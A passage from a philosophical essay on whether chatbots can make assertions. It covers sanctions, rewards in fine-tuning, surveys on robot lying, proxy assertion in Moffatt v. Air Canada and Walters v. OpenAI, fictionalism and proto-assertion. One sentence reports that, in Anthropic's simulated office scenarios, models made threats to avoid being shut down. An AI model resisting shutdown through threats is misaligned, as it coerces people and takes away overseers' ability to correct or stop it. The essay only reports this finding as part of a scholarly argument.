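Butlin and Viebahn suggest, without offering a theory of interests, that a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something to have interests. They see little reason to think that current chatbots meet either condition.

A less demanding notion of what is bad for something might allow chatbots to be sanctioned, but it would allow thermometers to be sanctioned too. Drought is bad for an oak, although the oak presumably feels nothing and cares about nothing. Losing credibility may be bad for a chatbot in the same way, because developers withdraw models that people don't trust. But people also throw away thermometers they don't trust. If being discarded is enough to make lost credibility bad for something, the sanction condition no longer excludes anything it was meant to exclude.

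Consciousness alone would not be enough to make a chatbot sanctionable. A conscious chatbot might enjoy chess problems but not care whether anyone believed what it said about Canberra. Losing credibility has to affect something the chatbot cares about, even if only indirectly. The teacher may not care about her reputation for its own sake, but she wants her pupils to pass their exams, and they will learn less from her if they don't believe her. A chatbot with a lasting aim of its own that depended on people's cooperation would be in a similar position.

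### Whether a lowered reward is a sanction

Reinforcement learning can give a false answer a lower reward than a true one. But this reward is only a number that guides changes to the model's weights, so a lower one does not clearly count as a sanction.

In the earlier example, training made "Sydney" less likely because its reward of 0 was 0.4 below the model's average. If the developers add 100 to every reward, "Sydney" gets 100 and the average is 100.4, which produces the same change in the model. Subtracting 100 from every reward would also produce the same change. A slightly smaller bonus is very different from a large fine for an employee, but only the differences between rewards matter for a model trained in this way, so a low reward is not in itself a penalty.

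The change to the weights might instead be bad for the model. It makes the model less likely to answer "Sydney", just as recalibration makes the thermometer less likely to read 15 degrees. But a change is bad for something only if it frustrates one of its interests, such as an interest in staying as it was, so we again need to know whether the model has any interests.

Rewards also don't always match the norm of assertion. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, a reward based on people's evaluations favoured convincing arguments, whether or not their conclusions were right. A true but unconvincing answer could get a low reward without breaking any norm of assertion. LaMDA's fine-tuning also did not use reinforcement learning, so if lowered rewards were sanctions, Sparrow's developers could have used them but LaMDA's could not.

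Butlin and Viebahn require that the agents with which a system interacts be able to sanction it. Raters interacted with Sparrow during training, but later users may not be able to sanction it. If a user asks for the capital of Australia after training has stopped and Sparrow answers "Sydney", her loss of trust has no effect on the model. She is like a stranger who hears a lie from a man whose parents used to punish him for lying. The punishments may explain why he seldom lies, but they are not a sanction for this lie. The stranger can still tell him off or warn others about him, and he may mind. The user can do the same to Sparrow, but no one has identified a way in which it could mind.

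Löhr emphasises that the entitlements and commitments of speech are directed and interpersonal. The false answer misled the user, so the complaint is hers, and a rater's verdict on a different answer months earlier doesn't address it.

The person misled by a false statement need not impose the penalty herself. A patient whose doctor lies to him may have to leave the punishment to a medical board, which may take years to act. It also seems to matter little that a reward model usually did the scoring in Sparrow's training, since a speed camera can help enforce a speed limit without being a driver. Developers could collect users' complaints about false answers and use them in the next round of training, which would connect the retraining to the particular statement and the person it misled. Whether the retraining was a sanction would depend on whether the retrained model was still the same speaker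 and whether retraining was bad for it.

### Speakers with little to lose

People sometimes make assertions to listeners who can do little to hurt them. The table compares some of these speakers with the thermometer and with a chatbot trained on human feedback.

| Speaker or device | Hearers track its credibility | It is sensitive to this | Losing credibility is bad for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer with a button | Yes | Yes | No |
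| Fine-tuned chatbot | Yes | Perhaps | Not on Butlin and Viebahn's view |
| Dying woman | Yes | Yes | Hardly, in the time she has left |
| Author of an unsigned leaflet | Not from one leaflet to the next | Yes, if she hides her name for this reason | Not while she is unknown |
| Man who wants nothing from anyone | Yes | Perhaps | No |
| Toddler | Loosely | Much less than an adult | Not in any robust sense |

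The threat of lost credibility weakens quickly as further conversations become less likely. As a rough calculation, suppose a woman would gain 5 units of whatever she values by lying, and would lose 1 in each later conversation because people distrust her. If the chance of another conversation is always p, she can expect p/(1 − p) more of them. When p is 0.9, she can expect nine, so she would lose more than she gained. When p is 0.5, she can expect only one. In the last hour of her life, she can expect to lose almost nothing by lying, yet if she tells her son where she has hidden some money, she is surely making an assertion. Common-law courts made an exception to their rules against hearsay for certain statements by dying people, traditionally because the dying no longer had a motive to lie and feared divine judgement. Divine judgement would be a sanction, though not one that hearers impose.

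Butlin and Viebahn have a fairly good answer to this case, because their requirement concerns the capacity for assertion. Other people have been able to sanction the woman all her life, and her son's disbelief might hurt her even now.

A similar answer works for anonymous speakers. Suppose somebody pushes unsigned leaflets under people's doors, claiming that the tap water is unsafe. Readers can dismiss the claim but can't hold it against the writer. They would be entitled to criticise her if they found out who she was, as Marsili says of the untraceable prank caller. She could then be sanctioned without having changed in any way, whereas a chatbot, on Butlin and Viebahn's view, would first have to acquire interests.

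Indifference to reputation is a more serious problem. Many people who say they don't care whether anyone believes them are wrong about their own interests, like the shepherd boy in Aesop's fable who kept crying wolf for fun until a wolf came. But a hermit might really want nothing from anyone. When travellers ask him the way, he tells them truthfully that the left-hand path leads to the village. He understands his words, believes them and intends to inform the travellers. He seems to be making an assertion, even though he wouldn't mind or be any worse off if they stopped believing him.

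The hermit is the sort of speaker that the thermometer example couldn't provide, and he counts against the condition about harm. Butlin and Viebahn could reply that he is a human being and might come to care about his credibility. But that would be a change in him, whereas discovering the name of the leaflet's author doesn't change the author. If such possible changes count, it is unclear why a chatbot's shouldn't. Butlin and Viebahn could also say that credibility is good for people whether or not they care about it, but they would then have to explain what good it does the hermit.

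Small children are a problem for a different reason. They have interests, but Williams and Bayne see no robust sense in which losing credibility is bad for them. If a child calls a rhinoceros a dinosaur, somebody corrects her, and she may get it right next time. Adults trust what children say more as the children grow older and prove more reliable. Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello also found evidence that young children have a rudimentary grasp of the norms of assertion. A toddler who says "Zoo!" may not yet be asserting anything, but it is harder to deny that a four-year-old is making an assertion when she tells her father that the cat has been sick. Williams and Bayne argue from such cases that openness to sanctions comes in degrees, as part of their case for a category of partial assertion.

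### Whether a norm can bind without sanctions

Timothy Williamson's rule that one must assert only what one knows includes no penalties, and such rules can apply to things that have nothing to lose. A chess program that moves a bishop along a row has made an illegal move, even though losing the game is not bad for it. Programs also play each other in tournaments, so the rules don't require a human opponent.

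A defender of the sanction requirement can reply that chess has written rules, which tournament organisers can extend to programs. Nobody issued the rules of assertion, which presumably exist because people hold one another to them. Schlangen similarly argues in *Norm Participation Grounds Language* that language rests on public and authoritative standards for doing things right.

A practice may need sanctions to survive even if some of its participants can't be sanctioned. Foreign diplomats are largely immune from prosecution, but international law still obliges them to respect their host country's laws. A diplomat who drives through a red light has broken the law, even if the police can do nothing about it. If nobody could ever be penalised for this, the rule might die out. Similarly, sanctions between people could sustain the norm of assertion, which could then apply to chatbots too. The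 comparison is imperfect because a diplomat's government can waive her immunity, and a fine would then be bad for her. But it shows that we need a further argument to conclude that every speaker must be open to sanctions just because the practice needs them.

Anyone who rejects the requirement still has to explain why the norm doesn't apply to talking clocks. An alternative is to require at least an implicit grasp of the norm. Williams and Bayne cite Williamson, among others, for the view that implicit understanding is enough, and they think it plausible that chatbots have some, because their behaviour largely conforms to the norms. The worksheet experiment by Zheng and colleagues also suggests that models can recognise when the norm applies to somebody else's words. The hermit has this grasp and a clock doesn't, so the alternative seems to fit the difficult cases better than the condition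 about harm. It is also much more favourable to chatbots.

### Memory, later learning and preferences

Developers could remove some of the differences between a chatbot and a human speaker. Suppose a chatbot that remembers its conversations tells a user that Sydney is the capital of Australia. He later complains that he lost a quiz because of this, and from then on the chatbot checks its geography before answering him and shows him its sources. It now responds to its standing with a particular hearer, so it meets the condition about sensitivity more fully than Sparrow did. If its weights also continued to change after release, his complaint could affect the answers that other people get.

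Neither change would help with the condition about harm, because the greenhouse thermometer already has a simple version of both. It counts the presses and recalibrates while in use. Memory would help in another way. A chatbot that kept a single record of its claims and the complaints about them would be easier to treat as one speaker, which could lose credibility, than a million separate conversations are.

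Stable preferences would be directly relevant to the condition about harm. A system might spend months organising a conference, writing to hotels and speakers on its own. If it kept sending them false dates, they would stop believing its messages and the work would stall. That would be bad for the person who wanted the conference, but it would be bad for the system only if it frustrated something the system itself wanted. Similarly, a delivery robot's flat battery is bad for the customer but not obviously for the robot.

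A chatbot's saying that it minds losing credibility would not be enough to show that it does. Magnus and colleagues point out that chatbots apologize because they echo the kinds of things that people say, and the same is true of "I hate getting things wrong." The chatbot's choices would be better evidence. Researchers could give a system with memory the option of correcting an old mistake, even though this would make it do worse on its present task. They could vary whether the mistake was its own or another system's, and whether the people it deals with will remember the mistake. If the system cares about its credibility, it should sacrifice more of its performance to correct its own mistakes, especially when people will remember them. The evidence would be stronger if it did so in unfamiliar settings and when its instructions didn't mention reputation.

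In Anthropic's simulated office scenarios, models made threats to avoid being shut down, which is some evidence of purposeful behaviour. But they were protecting their continued operation rather than their credibility.

Critics may object that training could produce any such behaviour. The behaviour would then be weaker evidence that the model cares about its reputation, since we would expect a model rewarded for protecting its reputation to do so whether or not it cared. But this would not show that the model didn't care, since evolution and upbringing have rewarded people for protecting their reputations, and people do care about them. If interests require consciousness, even very consistent choices might not settle whether the model has interests, because those choices could occur without any experience.

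### Whether people call machines liars

Philosophers may disagree about these conditions, but ordinary speakers enforce the norm of assertion, so it is worth knowing whether they apply it to machines. Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested this with a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so he says that she isn't in the hotel. In half the versions, Ken is an experienced human employee, and in the other half he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. His statement is either false or, because the manager has gone out without his knowing, accidentally true.

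Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and analysed the answers of 333. Each participant read one version.

| | Human Ken | Robot Ken |
|---|---|---|
| Said that he lied, when his statement was false | 92% | 92% |
| Said that he lied, when his statement was accidentally true | 75% | 64% |

The difference in the second row was not statistically significant, but only 143 people read those versions. If about half of them read about the human and half about the robot, the margin of error is about 15 percentage points either way, so the real difference could be substantial. In every version, about three-quarters of participants or more said that Ken intended to deceive the guest, although they said so more often of the human when the statement was accidentally true. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved from 1 to 7. They blamed him more when his statement was false, but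 whether he was a robot made no significant difference.

On the usual definition, to lie is to assert something one believes to be false, so people who call a robot a liar seem to accept that it can assert things. But these people had read a story in which the robot, Ken, "knows" and "thinks", and critics of chatbot assertion deny that chatbots can do either. The results show that people will apply the word "lie" to a machine if they are told that it has the relevant thoughts, but not that they would attribute those thoughts to LaMDA.

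The study also doesn't count against the sanction requirement. Participants said both that the robot lied and that it deserved blame, so they may have assumed that it was open to something like a sanction, although blaming a robot doesn't make the blame bad for it. To test whether people think a robot must be open to sanction in order to lie, researchers could describe one for which losing everyone's trust would make no difference, and ask whether it can still lie.

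People also distinguish between kinds of machine lie. Cyprus Mail's *If robots could lie, would we be okay with it?* (2024) reports a study led by Andres Rosero at George Mason University, in which participants judged three robots. The first lied about something other than itself, the second hid an ability, and the third pretended to have an ability it lacked. Participants recognised all three as deceptive, but 58 per cent thought the first robot's lie was justified, and on average they disapproved of the other two. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that the first robot lied to spare someone pain, so participants seem to have accepted white lies from a robot as they would from a person. They were judging described scenarios, though, and might react differently if a robot lied to them.

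Kneer now leads Norms in Language-based Human-AI Interaction (NIHAI), a project on what people expect of conversations with AI. ERA-LEARN's *Norms in language-based Human-AI Interaction* lists it as running from March 2025 to February 2028. In *Kommunikation zwischen Mensch und Maschine*, the University of Graz, where he works, describes a preliminary study with more than 3,000 participants. Participants imagined asking at an airport counter for the gate of a flight to Paris and being told it was gate 42. In different versions, the person at the counter guessed wrongly, guessed correctly, knew the answer, or said "gate 42" because the flight normally leaves from there.

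Most participants disliked the guesses, even the correct one. They accepted the answer based on the usual gate, even if it was wrong, because the speaker had a good reason for it. When a chatbot gave the answer, they counted the communication as successful only if the information was correct. The announcement gives no percentages, so the size of the difference is unclear.

If participants were applying a norm of assertion to the chatbot, it was stricter than the one they applied to the person. They may instead have judged the chatbot as they would an instrument. The man whose cat was stolen can be excused for saying that he had a cat at home because he had good reasons to believe it, but this excuse doesn't apply to a thermometer that gives a wrong reading. This explanation would fit Butlin and Viebahn's view that a chatbot's outputs may have a descriptive function without being assertions.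 A third explanation is that people expect a chatbot to look up the current gate, so they don't accept "it normally leaves from there" as a good enough reason from a machine. Researchers could test this by telling participants that the chatbot and the person at the counter have the same information.

According to the University of Graz, people lose all trust in a chatbot when they realise that it may be deliberately giving them false information. Butlin and Viebahn describe this response in their condition about hearers, but it does not show how the chatbot is affected.

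The project's other results so far concern related questions. HERA's *NIHAI*, a progress report, describes an experiment by Kneer and Juri Viehoff in which participants were more likely to want the fair option chosen over the one with the greatest overall benefit when an AI system, rather than a person, was choosing. In another study, Kneer, Michele Loi and Markus Christen compared people's trust in an AI system with their trust in a human expert of the same ability. How well people calibrated their trust varied significantly by domain, so they may judge a machine's credibility less accurately in some fields than in others. The project's main experiments on norms of assertion for chatbots and people are still under way, as is a study of how training on human feedback relates to those norms.

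## Proxy assertion, pretence and proto-assertion

A user who learns from a chatbot that Canberra is the capital of Australia may later say that the chatbot told her so. Anyone who denies that chatbots make assertions should explain why this remark sounds natural. Williams and Bayne complain that several philosophers who deny it, including Butlin and Viebahn, don't offer a satisfactory explanation.

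Somebody else may be making the assertion while the chatbot only delivers it, or users may be pretending that the chatbot makes assertions. Williams and Bayne think that the chatbot does something partway between asserting and not asserting. Cappelen and Dever expect philosophers to revise the concept of assertion so that it covers machines.

### Speaking on somebody's behalf

People and organisations often act through others. For example, a company files for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, and the United States enters into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it (Ludwig 2017, *Proxy Agency*). Similarly, a company announces something when its spokesperson speaks in the right conditions. The spokesperson is the proxy, and the company is the principal.

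In *Artificial Speech and Its Authors* (2013), Philip Nickel applies this idea to programs that generate language. He compares them to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop to buy flour. The girl does the talking, but her father is responsible for what she says. Nickel accepts that a program, unlike a loudspeaker, can compose original messages, but he thinks it absurd to hold a computer accountable for an assertion or a promise. In his view, the responsibility belongs to people or companies, or to nobody, and laws or conventions can settle which.

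This view is attractive because it allows for a real assertion even though the chatbot seems to lack beliefs and intentions. The father has both, and he will be embarrassed if his daughter asks for the wrong thing.

Green and Michel, in *What Might Machines Mean?* (2022), discuss a police department that uses an AI system to issue fines for traffic offences. The department implicitly endorses whatever the system issues. Suppose a notice states that a car was travelling at 70 kilometres an hour in a 50 zone. Even if no officer saw the car or read the notice, the department has made a claim about the car's speed. If the equipment was faulty, the driver can demand that the department withdraw the claim. Green and Michel's account explains what such a machine does without attributing intentions to it, which they regard as an advantage.

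Chirag Arora has defended a version of the view that applies to much simpler machines, including talking clocks and thermometers. On this version, a clock that announces "It is four o'clock" makes a proxy assertion, but it is not obvious whose. The manufacturer can promise that the clock will keep time, but can't know whether its owner has set it correctly. If the owner never sets it, it seems wrong to say that the manufacturer tells him something false whenever the clock announces the wrong time.

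### Conduits and spokespeople

Butlin and Viebahn distinguish two ways of speaking for somebody else. A press officer who reads out a statement the minister wrote is a conduit for the minister's assertion. She could do this in a language she doesn't understand. But when journalists ask questions the statement didn't cover, she has to work out what the minister would say. Butlin and Viebahn think a spokesperson with this much freedom can be seen as making her own assertions about what the minister believes. She needs to understand the questions, and people can hold it against her if she misrepresents the minister.

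Williams and Bayne turn this distinction into a dilemma for the proxy view. If a chatbot is only a conduit, it is like a talking clock, and the view leaves out the ways a chatbot resembles a speaker. If it is more like the press officer answering questions, it needs the abilities that the proxy view was supposed to make unnecessary.

A defender can reply that some proxies fit neither description. A bank's computer prints "Your balance is $412.60" on a customer's statement. Nobody at the bank composed that sentence or knew the figure in advance, so the computer isn't passing on a message someone had already written, and it doesn't work out what the bank believes either. The sentence is the bank's because the bank has decided to stand by whatever the program prints. The police department has made a similar decision about its notices, and a company could make one about a chatbot, even though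 a chatbot's sentences vary much more.

This reply answers the dilemma facing the proxy view, but not the other part of Williams and Bayne's objection, that the chatbot's resemblance to a speaker needs explaining. It also limits the view to cases where somebody has decided to stand by what the chatbot produces.

### Who the principal would be

It is hard to find anyone who has made that decision for a general-purpose chatbot. Williams and Bayne cite Ori Freiman's point that such a chatbot generates its words without direct human involvement. Your brother is the speaker when Siri reads out his text message, but no person seems to be speaking through a chatbot when it explains why Canberra became the capital.

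Green and Michel describe machines as proxies for the engineers who designed them. But an engineer who improved Sparrow's search queries never agreed to answer for its claims about Australia. *AI Agents are not ready*, which is about AI systems that carry out tasks, lists other parties that determine what such a system does, including the company that trained the model, the provider that runs it, the developer of the application, the suppliers of its tools and data, and the user who gives it instructions. The paper makes the legal point that agency law is designed for one principal and one agent, while control of these systems is spread over the whole group.

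Users are sometimes the principals. A manager who asks a chatbot to draft an email, reads the draft and sends it has asserted its contents. But if she asks the chatbot for the capital of Australia, it can't be answering on her behalf, because she is the one who wants to know.

The proxy view therefore seems true of some chatbots in some settings. Williams and Bayne acknowledge that its defenders may consider this limited scope a virtue. But the view would still not explain most conversations with general-purpose chatbots, which are the ones that make people wonder whether chatbots assert things.

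### The airline's chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) is a very favourable case for the proxy view. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of their ticket's issue date. The answer linked to a page on the same website, according to which the airline did not give the reduction after travel. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and then applied for the reduction, but the airline refused.

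The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims, ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The airline had argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it. It also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the website against another.

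The principal is easy to identify here because the chatbot was on the airline's website, answering questions about the airline's fares. An airline can also be harmed by losing money and customers, so the doubts about whether anything is bad for a chatbot don't apply.

But a company can be liable without asserting anything, as when a customer slips on a shop's wet floor. Air Canada was liable for negligent misrepresentation, which is closer to assertion because it requires an inaccurate or misleading representation. Even so, the tribunal did not treat the chatbot as a proxy. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026) explains that the common law of agency covers consensual relationships in which one person acts under another's control. A website's owner can be responsible for what is on it even though the website doesn't consent to anything.

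If the airline made an assertion through the chatbot, it told Moffatt that the reduction was available after travel and, on the linked page, that it was not. The proxy view can allow this, since a company with two badly briefed employees can contradict itself in the same way. The case would then show that a principal can use a proxy to assert something that nobody in the organisation believes.

Fine-tuning for correctness did not directly affect the tribunal's decision. The tribunal remarked that Air Canada had provided no information about the nature of its chatbot, and decided the case without it. It also doesn't matter on the proxy view whether the chatbot's outputs have a descriptive function of their own, because the principal makes the assertion. But the training might affect whether a company has taken reasonable care and whether it would be wise to stand by the chatbot's answers.

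A later American case, *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), had the opposite outcome. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit and received the false answer that the radio host Mark Walters was accused of embezzlement. Walters sued for defamation. A Georgia trial court ruled for OpenAI, partly because a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as a statement of fact. ChatGPT had displayed a warning that it could not open the document he had linked to, and OpenAI's terms warned users about errors. The court also found that Walters had proved neither fault by OpenAI nor recoverable damages.

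These are decisions by a small-claims tribunal and a trial court, under different laws, so they don't establish a general rule. Still, the difference fits the idea that a principal has to stand by the proxy's words. Air Canada offered its chatbot to customers as a source of information about the airline, while OpenAI told people to check what ChatGPT produced. But a warning may not always prevent an assertion. A newspaper that printed "Some of these reports may be false" on its front page would still be asserting what the reports state. The newspaper's editors chose each report, though, whereas nobody at OpenAI chose the sentence about Walters.

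### A gap between speaker and hearer

Löhr thinks identifying a company to blame leaves something out. He accepts the proxy view for simple transactions. If I order chocolate through Amazon's Alexa and receive socks, Amazon owes me an apology, just as if I had clicked a button on its website. But he also imagines a future assistant, Alexa 2.0, which keeps learning from its owner after she buys it. It tells her the sun is shining when it isn't. It agrees to turn on the oven at six, but she comes home to cold food.

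Amazon's technicians examine the assistant and find nothing wrong with it. Amazon sold it as a device that would make mistakes while it learned, and nobody at the company could control or predict this one. If the mistakes continued for months, the owner could complain that the product was defective, but her present complaint is that she was told something false. A speaker owes the truth to the person she is speaking to. According to Löhr, only the chatbot is in the right position to owe the owner the truth, and it doesn't seem capable of owing anybody anything. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

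LaMDA and Sparrow fit this argument less well than Alexa 2.0, because neither went on learning from a particular owner. Their developers still couldn't predict each answer, but people are often held responsible for speech they couldn't predict. For example, a hotel doesn't know exactly what a trainee receptionist will say. If she tells a guest the wrong time for breakfast, the hotel owes the guest an apology, even though she is still learning.

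Löhr could answer that the guest also has a complaint against the trainee herself, whereas a user has no such complaint against the chatbot. That is true, but a bank customer has no such complaint against the bank's computer either, and a customer whose statement shows the wrong balance doesn't seem to lack anyone to complain to. A gap exists only if the chatbot is supposed to be a speaker in its own right. Löhr thinks we can't make sense of our conversations with sophisticated chatbots in any other way. Anyone who thinks we can, for instance by treating their answers like readings from an instrument, will not see a gap.

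Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, argue that the lack of a responsible speaker also affects what we may believe. (Robert Sparrow has no connection with DeepMind's chatbot.) They borrow Robert Brandom's example of a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. If the parrot is reliable, we can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, as we could from a photocell. But the parrot hasn't given us its word, and it can't answer for the claim if we question it. Sparrow and Flenady think the outputs of AI systems are like these squawks.

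Sparrow and Flenady argue that a person can turn a machine's output into a proper justification by vouching for the machine. Designers, manufacturers and regulators do this so often that we think we are relying on the machine when we are relying on them. The person vouching need not be able to explain how the machine works. It can be enough that she has observed over time that it is reliable, provided that others have good reason to respect her judgement. But she remains responsible, and if somebody disputes an output, replying that "the machine said so" is an excuse, not a reason. The community can also decide later that it was wrong to rely on the machine, so Sparrow and Flenady conclude that people can hide the testimony gap but never close it.

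Vouching for a machine differs from asserting each thing it produces. Suppose a company guarantees that at least 95 per cent of its chatbot's answers are true, and 960 out of 1,000 turn out to be. If the company had asserted every answer, it would have made 40 false assertions. Because it vouched only for the chatbot's reliability, it made one assertion, which was true. A user who received one of the false answers had good reason to believe it, but the company still kept its guarantee. Vouching can therefore explain how people learn from chatbots even if nobody asserted the particular things they learned.

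On this account, fine-tuning for correctness can raise the level of accuracy that a company can honestly guarantee. LaMDA's groundedness was far too low for a guarantee of 95 per cent. But greater accuracy only makes errors rarer, and does not make anyone answerable for those that remain.

### Chatbots as characters in a game

A chatbot without a principal might only seem to make assertions because its users are pretending that it does. In *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, Mallory (2023) thinks that, on most theories of meaning, the outputs of present chatbots mean nothing because they were not produced with the intention to communicate. Yet people obviously treat the outputs as meaningful and learn from them. Mallory tries to reconcile these claims by proposing that the outputs have meanings only within a game of make-believe.

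The theory of make-believe comes from the philosopher Kendall Walton. When children play at being parents, a doll serves as a prop, which determines what they are supposed to imagine. If the doll falls in a puddle, the baby in the game is wet. Props don't need to be made for the purpose. An actor could use a banana as the dagger that stabs Caesar, and Walton points out that we could enjoy a story even if natural cracks in a rock had spelled it out. So a chatbot's text can serve as a prop even if there was no intention behind it.

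Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a simple program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s. ELIZA played a therapist called DOCTOR, mostly by turning what people typed into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on it for months, but after a few exchanges with DOCTOR, she asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum took this as a sign of delusion, but Mallory finds that hard to believe. If she had really thought the program was an intelligent being, she should have been amazed to be among the first people to meet one, and perhaps worried about switching it off at night. Mallory thinks it more likely that she was absorbed in a game, like someone who cries at a play, and didn't want a colleague to watch.

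This view explains quite well how people can talk to ticket machines without believing that anyone is there. It can also explain why people complain of hallucinations in answers to factual questions but not in stories. In the game, the chatbot is a helpful assistant who sometimes states facts and sometimes makes up a story on request, as a character in a novel might.

The harder task is to explain how anyone can learn about the real world this way. Walton distinguishes between imagining things for their own sake and using make-believe to learn about the prop or the world. A teacher may tell pupils to imagine Italy as a boot so they remember that the town of Crotone lies in the arch. Similarly, on Mallory's view, someone who tells her friends that "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is saying something literally false, because Siri says nothing. Her friends discard the pretence that Siri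 speaks and learn when the film starts.

Users are right to trust Siri and not a Ouija board because of how each works. One of Mallory's questions is whether a system tends to produce true sentences rather than false ones. Fine-tuning for correctness can create this tendency. The exchange is still a game of pretence, not a real conversation, but fine-tuning lets users safely rely on more of the system's output in ordinary life.

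LaMDA's training involved a similar distinction, because crowdworkers checked its claims about the world but not those about its persona. A user who knew this could accept what it said about Rosalie Gascoigne and treat what it said about the three cakes as pretence.

### Whether the pretence makes chatbots too much like calculators

Mallory extends his account to pocket calculators. A calculator doesn't know what numerals are, but we treat "1 + 1" as a question and the "2" on the display as its answer. Williams and Bayne object that this treats calculators and chatbots alike. Mallory denies that progress from simple programs to modern chatbots has made their speech more real in any deep sense. In his view, it has made the characters more convincing, just as characters in recent computer games are more convincing than Pac-Man. Williams and Bayne think language models are closer than calculators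 to being speakers, in substance as well as in appearance.

Mallory has a reasonable reply to part of this objection. He separates what a network represents internally from whether its text means anything. A parrot's brain may represent the things around it, although its squawks are meaningless. He can therefore accept that a language model contains far richer representations than a calculator, and that this makes it a much better source of knowledge, while denying that richer representations amount to speech. Whether he is right to deny this depends on the earlier arguments about meaning, which support him less than he assumes. If a model's sensitivity to grammar and its use of public names are enough to give its words their usual meanings, users don't have to imagine that the words mean something.

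A more serious difficulty is that many users don't seem to be pretending. A woman who asks a chatbot how many tablets she can safely take, and then takes them, doesn't treat the answer like advice from a doctor in a film. Mallory could reply that the woman is using the pretence to learn about the world, like the pupils with the boot. But the pupils will readily say that Italy isn't really a boot, whereas the woman might well say that the chatbot really did tell her to take two tablets.

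Mallory accepts that some people are mistaken about chatbots, including some who argue with them on social media without realising what they are. He prefers to explain most conversations as make-believe because otherwise an enormous number of people would seem to be deluded. But "the chatbot told me" could instead be a convenient phrase that people use without thinking about what it implies. People who say that the sun has gone behind a cloud are likewise neither pretending that it moved nor deluded about astronomy.

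### Something between asserting and not asserting

Williams and Bayne think that the proxy view and the pretence view both wrongly assume that a chatbot either makes assertions in the full sense or contributes nothing of its own. Neither view is attractive when applied to small children. If a father asks his daughter what she did today and she answers "Zoo!", she isn't speaking for somebody else, and he isn't just imagining that she has told him something.

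Williams and Bayne compare learning to assert with learning to walk. When a child can take a few unsteady steps, it isn't very useful to argue about whether she can walk yet. They call her a proto-walker. Likewise, a proto-asserter has only some of the characteristic features of asserting, or has them only to a limited degree. They argue that both toddlers and advanced chatbots are proto-asserters, though with different strengths. The table summarises their comparison.

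| Feature | Toddlers | Advanced chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of words | Partial and sometimes confused | Partial, but perhaps firmer than a young child's for many concepts |
| Beliefs and intentions | Debatable | Some internal states that partly work like them |
| Sense of what others think | Limited, with great changes before school age | Unreliable, though perhaps some sensitivity to what the audience needs |
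| Grasp of the norms | Rudimentary | Closer to an adult's |
| Response to correction | Can learn from it | Appropriate in some systems |

The argument for this view is that the usual objections to chatbot assertion each concern something that comes in degrees. For example, some philosophers deny that a system without senses can understand words such as "red". But people who have been blind from birth partly understand the word, because they know how it relates to other words. Words such as "infinity" depend even less on the senses, and many recent systems process images and sound as well as text. Williams and Bayne make a similar point about belief. Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein hold that a language model can meet their standards for belief to varying degrees.

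On intentions, Williams and Bayne cite experiments by Eric Todd and colleagues, who found patterns of activity in language models that represent tasks, such as translating a word into Spanish or naming a country's capital. By adding or removing such a pattern, the researchers could make a model start or stop performing the task. These patterns resemble intentions because they guide what the model does. But the resemblance is limited, because the pupil with the worksheet could also intend to name a capital, whereas an intention to inform someone would have to include a hearer.

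Sanctions fit the same scheme. Butlin and Viebahn treat their conditions as a test that chatbots fail, whereas Williams and Bayne consider meeting two of three conditions a partial success.

Fine-tuning for correctness makes the most difference on this account. Butlin and Viebahn think a model that gains a descriptive function still doesn't assert anything, but for Williams and Bayne it has gained one of the features of an asserter. LaMDA and Sparrow would therefore be closer to being asserters than the pre-trained models they came from. Other kinds of fine-tuning could strengthen one feature and weaken another. Training for approval, for example, may teach a model to defend its claims more fluently but make its answers less sensitive to the truth.

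### Can a speech act come in degrees?

Green and Michel doubt whether it makes sense to perform a speech act in part. They regard promising, asserting, appointing and betting as "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Somebody who has placed a bet must pay if she loses, and it is hard to imagine what she would owe if she had only partly placed it. On this view, there must be some point at which a child begins to make assertions, even if nobody can tell when.

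Williams and Bayne could accept part of this. They are mainly concerned with the capacity for assertion, and a capacity may come in degrees even if each use of it doesn't. A learner's ability to drive improves gradually, but at every stage she has either run a red light or she hasn't. This wouldn't help with the girl's "Zoo!", though, because the question there is whether she has told her father something on this occasion, and Williams and Bayne want to leave room for an answer other than yes or no.

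Contract law suggests how proto-assertion could be possible. In many common-law countries, when an adult makes a contract with a child, the adult is often bound by it while the child may withdraw. The child has still made a contract, but one with only some of the usual consequences. An assertion also has several consequences, including the speaker's duty to answer challenges, the speaker's liability to blame, and the hearer's right to pass the claim on. A toddler's statement might have only some of these. This seems a better defence of proto-assertion than the comparison with walking, since it doesn't require the consequences themselves to come in degrees.

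Williams and Bayne have not said which consequences a proto-assertion has, and this is the main weakness of their account. A grandmother who hears "Zoo!" may well believe it, but she would probably check with the parents before telling anyone that the girl had been to the zoo. Moffatt relied on a chatbot's statement when buying tickets. Learning that the chatbot was a proto-asserter doesn't help unless we also know how far a hearer may rely on one and who has to make amends when it is wrong.

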